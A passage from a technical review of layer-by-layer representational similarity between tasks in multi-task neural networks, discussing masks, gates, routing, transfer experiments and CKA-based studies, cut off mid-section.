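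*DiSparse* describes a more abrupt change for dense prediction tasks, including segmentation, depth estimation and edge detection. The researchers computed a mask for each task on a shared trunk, using pairs of tasks on two datasets and five tasks on a third. For masks made before training, they estimated how strongly each weight affected one task's error, much as Leng and Xiong did for neurons, and kept the weights with the highest values. The masks overlapped less in deeper layers, with a sharp drop at what the researchers call a "watershed" layer.

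They conclude that tasks gain nothing from sharing parameters beyond that layer, and suggest using the watershed to decide where to split a network. This would avoid the trial and error that Misra and colleagues needed to find good splits.

However, low overlap alone doesn't show that the network should be split. Two tasks can use different weights in a shared layer without interfering with each other, and sharing the layer may still help by exposing it to more varied training. The way to decide whether to split is to train the network with splits before, at and after the watershed, and compare performance.

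The masks in *DiSparse* were also very similar before training. An untrained network has no learned features for the tasks to share, so this similarity must come from other sources, such as the images, the architecture and the random weights. This weakens the usual interpretation of high mask overlap, that the tasks have learned to rely on the same features.

### Gates inside a shared network

Şuteu and Şerban's gates are a gentler alternative to masks, because a task can turn a filter down without removing it. To find out where tasks part ways, they called a filter specialized if one task accounts for more than half of the total of its gates:

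$$\frac{\sigma(\gamma_{t,i})}{\sum_{s}\sigma(\gamma_{s,i})} > 0.5.$$

Suppose a filter's gates for three tasks are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The first task has 64% of the total, so the filter counts as specialized. If the gates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first task has only 38%, so the filter counts as shared even though the first task uses it just as heavily.

Şuteu and Şerban applied this definition of specialized filters to SegNet, a network for dense prediction. It learned three tasks on indoor scenes: labelling each pixel by object type, estimating depth, and estimating which way each surface faces. Deeper layers had a higher percentage of specialized filters. They point out that automated methods for designing multi-task networks also tend to place task-specific layers late.

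SegNet's depth corresponds only loosely to a classifier's because the second half of SegNet is a decoder that turns compressed features back into a full-size map. Its late layers are close to the output but also close to the input image in resolution, whereas a classifier's late layers have low resolution and more abstract features. The result is consistent with the idea that layers become specialized as they approach the output, but it is weaker evidence on whether more abstract features are the reason.

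Şuteu and Şerban also tested whether the gates identify filters that a task depends on. For each task, they removed the 200 filters with the highest importance and measured how much performance dropped on all three tasks. It dropped much more on the task whose filters they removed than on the others, which confirms that the gates identify such filters. This ablation doesn't confirm the rise with depth, because it didn't measure the drop layer by layer.

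In another check, they replaced the surface task with a copy of the depth task and added noise to the copy's labels. With little noise, the two depth tasks used nearly the same filters. As the noise increased, their gates became less alike and each task relied more on its own filters. So gate similarity responds to how closely two tasks are related, at least when the relationship is this simple. But noise also makes a task harder, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

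Even with specialization in the late layers, the tasks shared most of their capacity. Şuteu and Şerban measured this by treating each task's gates as a vector and calculating how much of it the other tasks' vectors could reproduce. This method is bound to show some sharing because gates are never negative. Even two tasks with gates drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 would have vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The absolute level of sharing is therefore hard to interpret, and differences between layers or tasks are more informative.

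Şuteu and Şerban describe their analysis as "descriptive rather than causal". The gates show how a trained network divided its filters among tasks, but not why. The division may partly reflect the gates' high learning rate, which allows filters to be assigned to tasks before the filters have changed much. Şuteu and Şerban also warn that the results might differ in a fine-tuned network, where the filters have already settled before the gates are added.

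### The closest case: 40 facial attributes

Şuteu and Şerban's CelebA experiment is the closest of these to the age-and-smile classifier. One network learned all 40 attributes from the same photographs. Task similarities computed from its gates were far more stable across training runs than those computed from ablations.

The tasks also formed groups that mostly make sense. "Smiling" was grouped with "High Cheekbones" and "Mouth Slightly Open". Hair colors were grouped with bangs and hats, and beards and mustaches formed their own group. Şuteu and Şerban suggest that tasks share filters when they concern the same region of the face. This doesn't explain the group containing "Bald", "Double Chin" and "Wearing Necktie", which are in different places but probably often occur in the same people. Gates may therefore reflect which labels occur together in the data as well as which features the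 tasks need.

These similarities cover the filters of the whole network at once, so they do not show how similarity changes with depth. The only result for a particular depth is a map of the encoder's representations of 1,000 photographs, with one point for each pair of photograph and task. Most tasks form separate clusters on this map, with some overlap. So by the end of the shared layers, the network represents the same face differently for different tasks.

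The map comes from t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that near neighbors stay close together but doesn't reliably show how far apart clusters are. Clusters could also separate because one task's activations are higher on average than another's, a constant difference that CKA would ignore. The map therefore can't be compared with a CKA score from Xie and colleagues' late layers.

The definition of a specialized filter doesn't help much here either. With 40 tasks, a filter that one task leaves fully open counts as specialized only if the other 39 gates add up to less than 1, or about 0.026 each on average, so almost any sharing would disqualify it. Cosine similarity, which Şuteu and Şerban already used on the network as a whole, is a more suitable measure. Calculating it from the gates one layer at a time would show how similarity between tasks changes with depth, with no further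 training.

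## Have dissimilar ends and a similar middle been observed?

No published RSA or CKA profile of a multi-task image classifier seems to show tasks that differ in the first layers, are alike in the middle and differ again at the end. Studies of masks and gates don't show this pattern either. Where they compare layers, tasks mostly share less in deeper layers. The nearest match is a 2017 experiment that counted how many separate sets of weights ten tasks used at each of three layers. A few other studies found part of the pattern, usually a first layer that tasks shared less than one would expect. The full pattern is clearer in a language model and in the human brain.

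### Ten digit tasks and three layers

In *Routing Networks*, Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2017) trained a network in which each task could take a different path. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to make ten yes-or-no tasks such as "3 or not 3". All the tasks shared four convolutional layers, which were followed by three fully connected layers. Each fully connected layer came in ten versions, called blocks, with different weights. A separate agent for each task picked one block per layer and learned by trial and error which choices gave accurate answers. Tasks whose agents picked the same block shared its weights, so comparing the tasks' paths compares their weights rather than their activations.

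In the example that Rosenbaum and colleagues present, the tasks used seven blocks in the first of these layers, four in the second and five in the third. They point out that this goes against the conventional advice to share early layers and separate later ones. The arrangement also worked well. Routed networks reached 99% accuracy, compared with 95% for networks that shared everything except the last layer. (Always answering "no" would score 90%.)

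Fewer blocks generally means more sharing, but the exact amount depends on how the tasks divide among the blocks. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and the counts allow these ranges:

| Routed layer | Blocks used | Pairs of tasks sharing a block |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 3 to 6 |
| Second | 4 | 8 to 21 |
| Third | 5 | 5 to 15 |

More pairs shared weights in the second layer than in the first, but the counts alone don't show that sharing then fell in the third.

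The tasks' use of seven blocks in the first routed layer is also about what chance would produce. If ten tasks each picked one of ten blocks at random, they would use 6.5 different blocks on average. They would use five or fewer about 15% of the time and four or fewer about 2%. Only the second layer therefore looks unusual. The low sharing in the first layer may not mean that the tasks needed different features there.

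A bigger problem is that the first routed layer is the fifth of the network's seven, and every task shares the four below it. A profile of the whole network would start with complete sharing, so this experiment can't show whether tasks differ in the layers that detect edges.

The amount of sharing also depends on how the agents learn. On CIFAR-100, a single agent choosing for all the tasks often used only one or two blocks per layer. For the MNIST tasks, the researchers added a reward for collaboration, which encourages agents to make the same choices. The 7–4–5 sequence is suggestive at most, because it is a single example and was produced under these design choices.

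### Separate first-layer weights for different characters

Prellberg and Kramer (2020), in *Learned Weight Sharing for Deep Multi-Task Learning by Natural Evolution Strategy*, also learned which set of weights each task should use, but they included the first layer. One of their experiments combined three tasks: recognizing digits, letters, and kuzushiji, a cursive form of Japanese writing. Each task had only 500 training images. At each of four layers, each task used one of three sets of weights.

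The method began with all choices equally likely. It then alternated between two steps:

1. Try several random assignments of weights to tasks, and make the ones with lower error more likely.
2. Train the weights by gradient descent, averaging over random assignments.

After training, each task kept its most likely set of weights at each layer. In four of ten repeats, all three tasks had separate weights in the first layer.

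Chance could again account for much of this apparent evidence for a dissimilar first layer. If each of three tasks were assigned one of three sets at random, all three would get different sets 22% of the time. This would happen in four or more of ten repeats about 16% of the time.

Some other evidence suggests that the tasks benefited from separate weights. Networks that shared every layer except the output had an error of 14.2%, compared with 12.8% for fully separate networks and 11.8% for the learned assignments. Which shared layer caused the higher error can't be determined from these figures.

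The result was different on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, where each alphabet was a task. Larger groups of tasks shared weights in the early layers of an 18-layer residual network. Full sharing reduced the error here to 11.0%, from 15.8% for separate networks.

One possible reason for the contrast is that the three character tasks came from different datasets, while all the Omniglot characters came from one. Early layers may need separate weights when the images differ, even if the tasks have similar goals. But the two experiments also used different architectures and very different numbers of tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

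*Joint auto-encoders* (2017) describes a more direct test of where to share weights when the images differ. The researchers shared the deep layers of two networks and kept the shallow layers separate, expecting the separate layers to learn to convert both kinds of image into a common form. Sharing deep layers helped as much as sharing shallow ones when the kinds of image were similar, and helped clearly more when they were very different.

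That result concerns performance, and the designers chose which layers to separate. It suggests that a network with separate early layers and shared later ones can work well, but not that training would produce this arrangement on its own. As with masks, separate weights may compute nearly the same function.

### The same images, with unrelated tasks

The AlexNets that Scholte and colleagues trained avoid the problem of different images because both tasks used the same images and the same weights up to the output. They predicted that unrelated tasks would share features in early layers and use separate ones in later layers. Their network for recognizing objects and reading text mostly behaved this way, but the tasks shared less of the first layer than predicted.

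They compared each unit's contributions to the two tasks. The calculation is a form of ablation, but instead of setting a unit to zero they added noise to it:

1. Replace the unit's weights and bias with random values centered on the learned ones. Do this 100 times, and take a weighted average of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
2. Compare the odds of the correct class with and without the noise. If $p$ is the original probability and $p_{\setminus\theta}$ the average from step 1, the difference is

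$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}-\log_2\frac{p_{\setminus\theta}}{1-p_{\setminus\theta}}.$$

3. Drop the sign, and average over more than 500 test images and over all the classes in the task.

Suppose disturbing a unit lowers the probability of the correct object from 0.8 to 0.5. The odds fall from 4 to 1, so the unit's contribution for that image is 2. If the unit also contributes 2 to reading the text, it counts as fully shared.

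Because the measure drops the sign of each unit's contribution, a unit that helps with text but interferes with recognizing objects counts as shared. High sharing can therefore include conflict between tasks.

The results are colored maps with one cell per unit. In layers 2 to 5, units contributed to both tasks much more evenly in the related-task network than in the unrelated-task network. Sharing in the unrelated-task network decreased towards the later layers, though every layer still had some units that contributed to both tasks.

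The fully connected layers near the output are harder to interpret. In both networks, most units there contributed little to either task. Scholte and colleagues attribute this to the large number of units and to dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Their color scheme shows units with little effect on either task in the same color range as shared units, so the dark cells in these layers could mean that the tasks share many features, or only that no single unit matters much.

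Scholte and colleagues report that the tasks shared less of the first layer than expected. They suggest that reading text may depend on little more than horizontal and vertical lines, so the other first-layer filters would serve only the object task. However, they don't report that sharing was lower in the first layer than in the second, and they conclude that sharing decreases with depth. They also give no number for each layer, and they trained one network per pair of tasks, so the low sharing could be an accident of one training run.

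### A face network that shared its whole first layer

The study closest to the age-and-smile example found the opposite at the first layer. In *Stochastic Filter Groups for Multi-Task CNNs*, Bragman, Tanno and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate age and classify gender from the same face photographs. Each filter belonged to one of three groups: age only, gender only, or shared. The network learned each filter's weights and the probability that the filter belonged to each group.

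All the first-layer filters ended up in the shared group, and the proportion of task-specific filters grew with depth. The final arrangement was very similar whether the filters started out mostly shared, mostly task-specific, or with random assignment probabilities. When every filter started out firmly assigned to a group, the assignments changed much more slowly.

This is stronger evidence about the first layer than the other image studies provide, but the wiring favors sharing in early layers. A shared filter can take input only from the shared filters below it, while a task-specific filter can also take input from its own task's filters. If the first layer had no shared filters, any shared filters in the second layer would have no input.

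The design therefore makes it hard for a network to separate tasks early and combine them later. But it doesn't require tasks to share every first-layer filter, so a network that needed some separate filters could have kept them.

### Middle layers that suit several tasks

Networks that analyze photographs of the retina provide some support for a similar middle. In *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions* (2021), researchers trained networks, each to predict one characteristic of a person, such as sex or testosterone level. They used linear probes to predict other characteristics from each layer's activations. Probes on the middle layers tended to predict these other characteristics best, with peaks around layers 6–7 and 11–12. Layer 11 was the most consistent.

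This measures what a probe can read from activations, not how similar two networks' activations are. Early layers may do badly because the relevant information is there but not yet in a form that a linear probe can use. The probes also received one average value per channel, so they had fewer inputs at layers with fewer channels.

The researchers don't know why there were two peaks, and they note that correlations between the characteristics could have affected the results.

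### The full shape in language models and the brain

Leng and Xiong found dissimilar ends and a similar middle in a language model by comparing weights. They fine-tuned six copies of a model, each on a different task. Three tasks involved classification, such as judging whether a review is positive, and three involved generating text. In each copy, they identified the neurons most important for the task it had learned and those most important for a task it had not. They calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of the two groups and averaged the results over the six copies.

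In all three classification tasks that Leng and Xiong tested this way, similarity rose in the middle layers, then fell in the last layers to about its level in the first. Three text-generation tasks didn't have this pattern. Leng and Xiong suspected that the copies trained on classification had lowered the average, so they repeated the analysis with only the other three copies, and the pattern appeared. Their explanation is reasonable, but they chose the smaller set after seeing that the full set didn't fit.

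They also found that copies with higher similarity performed better on the new task, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.97, each calculated from only six copies.

It is not obvious how this result applies to image classifiers. No copy in this analysis learned several tasks at once. Both groups of neurons also come from the same copy, so any neuron in both groups has identical weights in each. The score therefore partly reflects how many neurons the tasks share, and it could rise in the middle because the tasks share more neurons there, even if the remaining neurons are no more similar.

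In *Multitask representations in the human cortex transform along a sensory-to-motor hierarchy* (2023), Ito and Murray analyzed brain scans of people performing 26 tasks. For each brain region, they measured the dimensionality of the activity patterns, roughly the number of independent ways the patterns vary from task to task. Dimensionality fell from sensory regions to the association regions between sensation and movement, then rose again towards motor regions.

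Patterns with lower dimensionality are often more alike, but not always. Patterns far apart on a single line can be very different, even though the line has only one dimension. The tasks also differed in what people saw and did, which could produce variety at both the input and output ends. In an image classifier whose tasks use the same photographs, only the outputs differ.

Ito and Murray also trained artificial networks to turn the visual patterns into motor patterns. These networks reproduced the compression and expansion only when their initial weights were small, so the tasks alone were not enough to produce this shape.

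### Other shapes outside image classification

In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) found differences between tasks early in the network but not late in it. Their networks received a simple stimulus and two cues. One cue specified which feature to judge, such as color or shape, and the other specified which finger to respond with. They changed one cue at a time and measured the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the change.

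When networks with attention mechanisms had trained on enough tasks, their first layers differed strongly between tasks and their later layers hardly differed. However, those first layers process the cues, so they differ partly because their input does, as they would if an image classifier received the task's name along with the photograph. Networks without attention mechanisms showed no such division between layers.

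Two other studies found nearly the reverse of this pattern. *M2Diff* (2026) describes a network that improves PET scans, which show activity in the body. One branch uses the PET scan and another uses an MRI scan of the same patient. CKA between the branches' activations was 0.62 in the shallow layers of the encoder, fell in its deeper layers, and then rose through the decoder to 0.99 in the last layer. The high similarity in the late layers makes sense because both branches produce the same kind of image, while the tasks in a multi-task classifier have different outputs.

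In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers to do five calculations, such as $a+b$ and $ab$, on pairs of binary numbers. They estimated each weight's contribution to each calculation and gave every layer a specialization score, which is higher when weights contribute mainly to one calculation. With ordinary training, the median scores over 30 networks were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the first, second and third hidden layers, so the middle layer was the most specialized.

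They then added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. With a mild penalty, the scores in the second and third layers rose to 0.44 and 0.48. With a stronger one, the third layer reached 0.88, the second had an intermediate score, and the first remained only weakly specialized. The tasks and architecture stayed the same, so changing the penalty alone turned a profile with a specialized middle into one where specialization increased with depth.

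## Why would the first and last layers differ between tasks?

The standard view that layers go from generic to specialized comes from experiments that transplant layers from one trained network into another. This view can explain why tasks differ in the last layers, but not why they would differ in the first. If tasks do differ in the first layer, the main candidate causes are that each task uses different images and that the network receives a task signal along with the image.

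### The transfer experiments

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observed in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural photographs nearly always learn first-layer filters that respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of color. This happens across datasets and training methods, including training without labels. The last layer of a classifier has to be specific to its task, because each of its outputs stands for one class. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere between the first and last layers.

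To find out where, they split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at random into two groups of 500. They trained an eight-layer network on each group, A and B, and then ran this test for each depth $n$ from 1 to 7:

1. Copy the first $n$ layers of network A and freeze them, so that further training can't change them.
2. Put new, random layers on top and train those on B's classes.
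3. As a control, do the same with the first $n$ layers of network B.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Performance dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7.

In the control, B's own layers also did worse when frozen, especially at layers 4 and 5, even though the task was the same. Neighboring layers had adapted to each other during training, and training new upper layers didn't restore this co-adaptation. Its loss caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, while specialization caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the middle layers would have looked more task-specific than they were.

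Here, a feature is "general" with respect to a given pair of tasks. Both of these tasks involved naming objects in photographs, and a random split puts cats and dogs in each half. When Yosinski and colleagues instead separated man-made objects from natural ones, features transferred less well between the two groups.

*On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* repeated the idea with less similar images, using the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the street photographs of house numbers in SVHN. Features learned from the CIFAR photographs transferred better than features learned from house numbers, even though the house-number network was trained on about 13 times as many images. So transfer between two tasks can work better in one direction than in the other. RSA and CKA can't show this difference because they give the same score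 in both directions.

Good transfer doesn't guarantee high similarity either. Similarity is high only if training on either task tends to produce the same filters, which is how Magill and colleagues defined a general layer. Networks trained on photographs repeatedly learn edge and color filters, which suggests that different tasks do produce the same filters, but only when the images are photographs.

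### How labels shape the last layers

Consider a network that learns only to detect smiles. Let $h$ be the activations just before the output, and let the network turn $w \cdot h$ into a probability $p$ that the face is smiling. With the standard classification loss,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the layers below so that $h$ moves against this gradient. Smiling faces move in the direction of $w$ and the others move the opposite way. This gives the network no direct reason to separate two smiling faces of different ages. An age network has a different $w$, which pushes those same two faces apart. RSA and CKA depend on how each network arranges the photographs, so both scores fall.

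If each network's last hidden layer kept only the label it was trained to predict, CKA for two yes-or-no labels would equal the square of the correlation between them. Unrelated labels would give 0, and labels with a correlation of 0.7 would give 0.49. Similarity between the late layers of separate networks can therefore partly reflect which labels tend to occur together in the photographs. Real networks keep more than the label. For example, Xie and colleagues could still read an object's category from the late layers of networks trained only on position or rotation.

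The same gradient also reaches the early layers, but a network can't safely discard much there. A single pixel carries almost no information about age or smiling, and predicting either one depends on edges and shading in much the same places. If an early layer loses some information, no later layer can recover it from that layer's output. The network can safely drop the lighting only after several layers have separated it from the shape of the mouth.

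*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) presents evidence of this late discarding. Mahaut and Baroni compared four large models on the same images. ViT and ConvNeXt had learned to classify labelled photographs, DINOv2 had learned without labels, and iGPT had learned to predict the next pixel. They grouped images by edge density, color warmth and texture, then checked how many of each image's ten nearest neighbors in a layer shared a group with it. About 15% would do so by chance.

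The figure was over 48% in the early layers of all four models. In the late layers, it fell considerably for the two classifiers but stayed high for DINOv2 and iGPT. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that a classifier no longer needs color or texture once it has extracted the meaning of the image. The iGPT results also fit this account, since the model grouped images by meaning best in its middle layers and less well towards its output, where it has to predict a pixel.

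The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training objective. DINOv2, for instance, is almost four times as large as the ViT. Discarding information also makes two classifiers diverge only when they discard different things. A network that predicts hair color, for example, has to keep color information that a smile network can discard. If the age and smile networks both discard the background color, they become more alike.

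### Conflict in the classification head

Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, looked for the layer where tasks conflict most. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. The tasks shared a frozen, pretrained network, three trainable layers on top of it, and a single classification head. They then trained one version of the model for each trainable layer, giving each task its own copy of that layer.

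If $W_{t,\ell}$ is the list of weights that task $t$ learned for its own copy of layer $\ell$, the conflict score is the average inner product over all pairs of the $T$ tasks:

$$S_\ell = \frac{2}{T(T-1)} \sum_{t<t'} \langle W_{t,\ell},\, W_{t',\ell} \rangle.$$

A negative score means that tasks tend to move the weights in opposite directions. The score comes from the researchers' analysis of linear models, in which learning tasks together helps more when their best weights have a larger inner product. The classification head had the most negative score, although it had fewer weights than the other layers. Giving each task its own copy of any layer improved performance, and the improvement was largest for the head.

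Some of this conflict comes from the experiment's design, in which a single head has to predict labels for ten tasks with unrelated classes. An ordinary multi-task classifier avoids this problem by giving each task its own head. The experiment is therefore a good argument for separate heads, but it is weaker evidence about the last layers of the trunk and no evidence about the early layers, which were frozen. Each task also had its own photographs, so differences between images may have added to the conflict.

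Other evidence shows that specialization starts before the head. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and then froze the weights. They learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for nine of the classes, while leaving the output layer's mask unchanged. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but changed little on the others, so some weights below the output layer mattered mainly for one class. When the missing class was "airplane", the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds. The result doesn't show how deep in the network these weights were.

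### Different images can lead to different first layers

In Wallingford, Li and colleagues (2022), *Task Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Task Learning*, the first layer did sometimes need to change. The method starts from a network trained on ImageNet and learns which layers to alter for a new task. The weights of layer $i$ become

$$w_i = \bar{w}_i + g_i\,\delta w_i,$$

where $\bar{w}_i$ are the original weights, $\delta w_i$ is a change learned for the task, and $g_i$ is either 0 or 1. Each layer has a learned score, and $g_i$ is 1 only if the score passes a threshold. A penalty on the scores discourages changes that don't improve performance enough.

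The researchers applied this to five datasets: flowers, cars, birds, paintings and sketches. In a 50-layer residual network, the final convolutional layers changed for every dataset. Some middle layers also changed, which counts against the idea that middle layers suit every task without modification. For sketches, the first convolutional layer also changed consistently across penalty strengths. This makes sense because sketches are line drawings, without the colors and textures of photographs.

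| Dataset | Share of layers changed in the residual network |
|---|---|
| Cars | 14.5% |
| Paintings | 20.8% |
| Flowers | 22.6% |
| Birds | 28.3% |
| Sketches | 43.4% |

These figures measure how far each task moved from ImageNet, and two tasks that both changed a layer may have changed it in similar ways. The average share of changed layers also depends on the starting network, rising from 26% to 37% when Wallingford and colleagues started from one trained to recognize scenes.

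The changes also depended on the architecture. In a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, the method changed layers throughout the network. It mostly changed the attention layers, which pass information between patches, and left alone the layers that process each patch separately. The type of layer predicted the changes better than depth did here.

Another of their experiments used DomainNet, which has the same labels for six kinds of picture, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings. A single network trained on all six reached an average accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 67.7% for six separate networks. The gap was much larger for quick drawings, at 54.7% against 73.2%. Since the labels were the same, differences between the images probably explain the gap, although six networks also have six times the capacity of one. Allowing the shared network some task-specific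 layers raised its average to 66.8%, with 46% more parameters than a single network. The results don't show whether those layers were early or late.

Separate early layers may help by converting different kinds of image into a common form, as *Joint auto-encoders* proposed. The evidence comes from transfer between MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digits with different image sizes. Moving the shared layer from the third position to the fifth raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.6% from MNIST to USPS, and from 83.2% to 86.9% in the other direction.

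The idea is plausible, but the gains are small. They are smaller than the spreads reported for the deeper version, which were 3.2 and 5.2 percentage points. The experiment also compared only two positions for these datasets, because their different image sizes ruled out sharing the earliest layers.

Early layers can also specialize when doing so doesn't improve performance. *The Devil is in Low-Level Features for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Segmentation* (2025) studied networks that outline objects in kinds of images that weren't in their training data. During training, the shallow layers became increasingly specific to the training images, which made the networks worse on new kinds. Freezing the first two stages at their ImageNet weights gave the best results. Training on two tasks with different image sources might therefore produce different early layers even if one set of filters could work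 for both.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) found much the same set of spatial patterns in the filters of convolutional networks in every layer from the second onwards, across datasets and tasks. The first layer behaved differently from the layers above it, which is not the same as first layers differing between tasks. This may be because only the first layer works directly on pixels.

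### A task signal that enters with the image

Tasks can also differ in the first layer when they use the same photographs and the same filters. Suppose the network receives the name of the task as an extra input. Before the activation function, the first layer computes

$$z(x,t) = Wx + u_t + b,$$

where $W$ holds the filters, $b$ is a constant and $u_t$ depends only on the task. Switching from age to smiling shifts each unit by the same amount for every photograph. CKA ignores such constant shifts, so at this point the similarity between the tasks is exactly 1.

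The tasks' representations diverge at the next step, which usually sets negative values to zero. Suppose a unit gives 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs in the age task, and the smile signal lowers each value by 2. The values become −1, 0 and 1, and setting the negative one to zero leaves 0, 0 and 1. The unit no longer distinguishes the first two photographs. A larger shift would switch the unit off, much as a task mask does.

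The first layer could then have a low similarity score even if its edge detectors are generic, because both tasks use the same $W$. The choice of measure also matters more than usual here because cosine similarity between raw activations, which Zhang and colleagues used, is sensitive to the constant shift.

### Can the labels alone change the first layer?

Neither explanation applies to separate age and smile networks that use the same photographs and receive no task signal. Their first layers could differ only because the networks learn to predict different things, or because of random variation between training runs.

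Training goals can apparently affect even the first layer. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes image classifiers trained partly on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The first-layer filters changed most in a version that learned only from soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. These filters became smoother and suppressed fine texture. In a version that also had a strong ordinary classification loss, the first-layer filters stayed close to those of a normally trained network.

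Age and smile networks both use an ordinary classification loss, so the loss gives little reason to expect their first layers to differ. A difference seems more likely when one task needs a much narrower range of features, as Scholte and colleagues suggested for reading text.

### Do tasks resemble each other where they share inputs or outputs?

Many of these results fit a simple hypothesis: tasks are most alike near whatever they have in common. If they share inputs, their early layers should be similar, and if they share outputs, their late layers should be. This gives four cases:

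| Inputs | Outputs | Example | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Age and smiling from the same photographs | High at the start, low at the end |
| Different | Same | Naming the same objects in photographs and sketches | Low at the start, high at the end |
| Same | Same | Adding or multiplying the same two numbers | High at both ends |
| Different | Different | Age from one photo collection, smiling from another | Low at both ends |

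If this hypothesis is right, the similarity between tasks in an ordinary multi-task classifier should fall from the first layer to the last, as most studies report. The first and last layers would both differ between tasks only if the tasks had different images as well as different labels.

Csordás and colleagues tested two of these cases with arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations and an extra input indicating which to perform. They froze the trained weights and learned a mask for each operation. The masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers.

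Part of the low overlap comes from the difference in mask size. The multiplication mask contained 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so even if it had included every weight in the addition mask, their Jaccard similarity would have been only about 0.26.

In the other experiment, a network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own input and output units. The operation was the same for both pairs, so the network could have reused its weights, but the two masks shared none in the first and last layers and few in between. In a feedforward network, removing the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

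The first and last layers have zero overlap because of how the network is wired. A weight attached to one pair's input units can't process the other pair's numbers, and the same goes for the output units. The hidden layers are more informative because the network could have shared weights there but mostly didn't. Its separate weights may still compute the same function.

Another of their experiments suggests that sharing outputs isn't enough to make tasks share weights. Every task was to recognize the same ten digits, but each scrambled the pixels differently. A network could handle a new task by learning a new first layer and reusing the later ones. But when it learned the tasks one after another, it shared few weights between them until it ran out of free ones. Sharing then rose, especially in the small output layer. The network shared much more in its later layers when the researchers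 initialized each new mask to favor weights already in use. Weight overlap therefore depends on spare capacity and the training procedure, as well as on the inputs and outputs.

The PET and MRI model in *M2Diff* has different inputs but a shared output, which could explain why its two branches become almost identical in the last layer. But other parts of the design also make the branches more similar. Both decoders receive a combination of features from the two encoders, and the training loss penalizes differences between the two outputs. The inputs also overlap, since both encoders receive the same noisy version of the target image, which may help explain why CKA was as high as 0.62 in the shallow layers.

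The researchers also trained a version without the combined features to see how much those features improved the images. Removing the penalty on different outputs from that version as well, then measuring CKA, would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared target alone.

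## What makes middle layers alike across tasks?

If tasks were alike only near the inputs or outputs that they share, similarity between age and smile networks should start to fall soon after the first layer. In practice it often stays high for much longer. In the 18-layer networks that Xie and colleagues trained, different tasks still had very similar representations at layer 11. There are at least four possible causes, and each leads to a different prediction:

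- The tasks depend on the same facts about the image. For example, both age and smiling depend on where the eyes and mouth are. Middle layers should then be less alike when two tasks need different facts.
- Joint training forces one code to serve several heads. Networks that each learn several tasks should then resemble one another more than single-task networks do, even if they have no task in common.
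- One easy feature dominates every representation. Similarity should then collapse when researchers remove that feature from the activations.
- Residual layers change little, because shortcuts carry most of the activations forward. Similarity should then be high after each shortcut and low inside the blocks.

Several of these causes could operate at once.

### Do the tasks need the same facts?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of sharing tasks and sharing data. The ColorShapeDigit800K dataset mentioned earlier is theirs. They trained pairs of 18-layer residual networks and varied what the two networks had in common:

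- In one set of experiments, both networks learned the same classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The share of training images that they had in common ranged from none to all.
- In another, each class counted as a task. The networks shared some of their classes, along with the images in those classes.
- In the third, both networks trained on the same ColorShapeDigit800K images, but with labels for different attributes.

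They then used mutual information to measure how much knowing the amount of overlap reveals about CKA. Shared tasks were more informative (0.566) than shared data (0.360), and the two together gave 0.747.

The comparison is rough, though, because the figure for shared data also averages in small language models and image generators, while the figure for shared tasks comes only from classifiers trained on one dataset. In addition, mutual information measures how well the overlap predicted CKA, not how much CKA rose with it.

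When networks shared classes along with their images, CKA usually rose with the overlap. But on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, when the test images came from classes that both networks had learned, CKA was higher for networks that shared fewer classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to a wider spread of features, which they saw in t-SNE maps. But uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances. The number of classes in the test images also grew with the overlap, so the scores come from different sets of images.

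The ColorShapeDigit800K experiment changed two things about the tasks at once:

| Task overlap | Labels for the first network | Labels for the second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shape (8 classes) | Digit (10 classes) |
| Partial (one example) | Shape and digit (80) | Shape and color (80) |
| Full | Shape, digit and color (800) | Shape, digit and color (800) |

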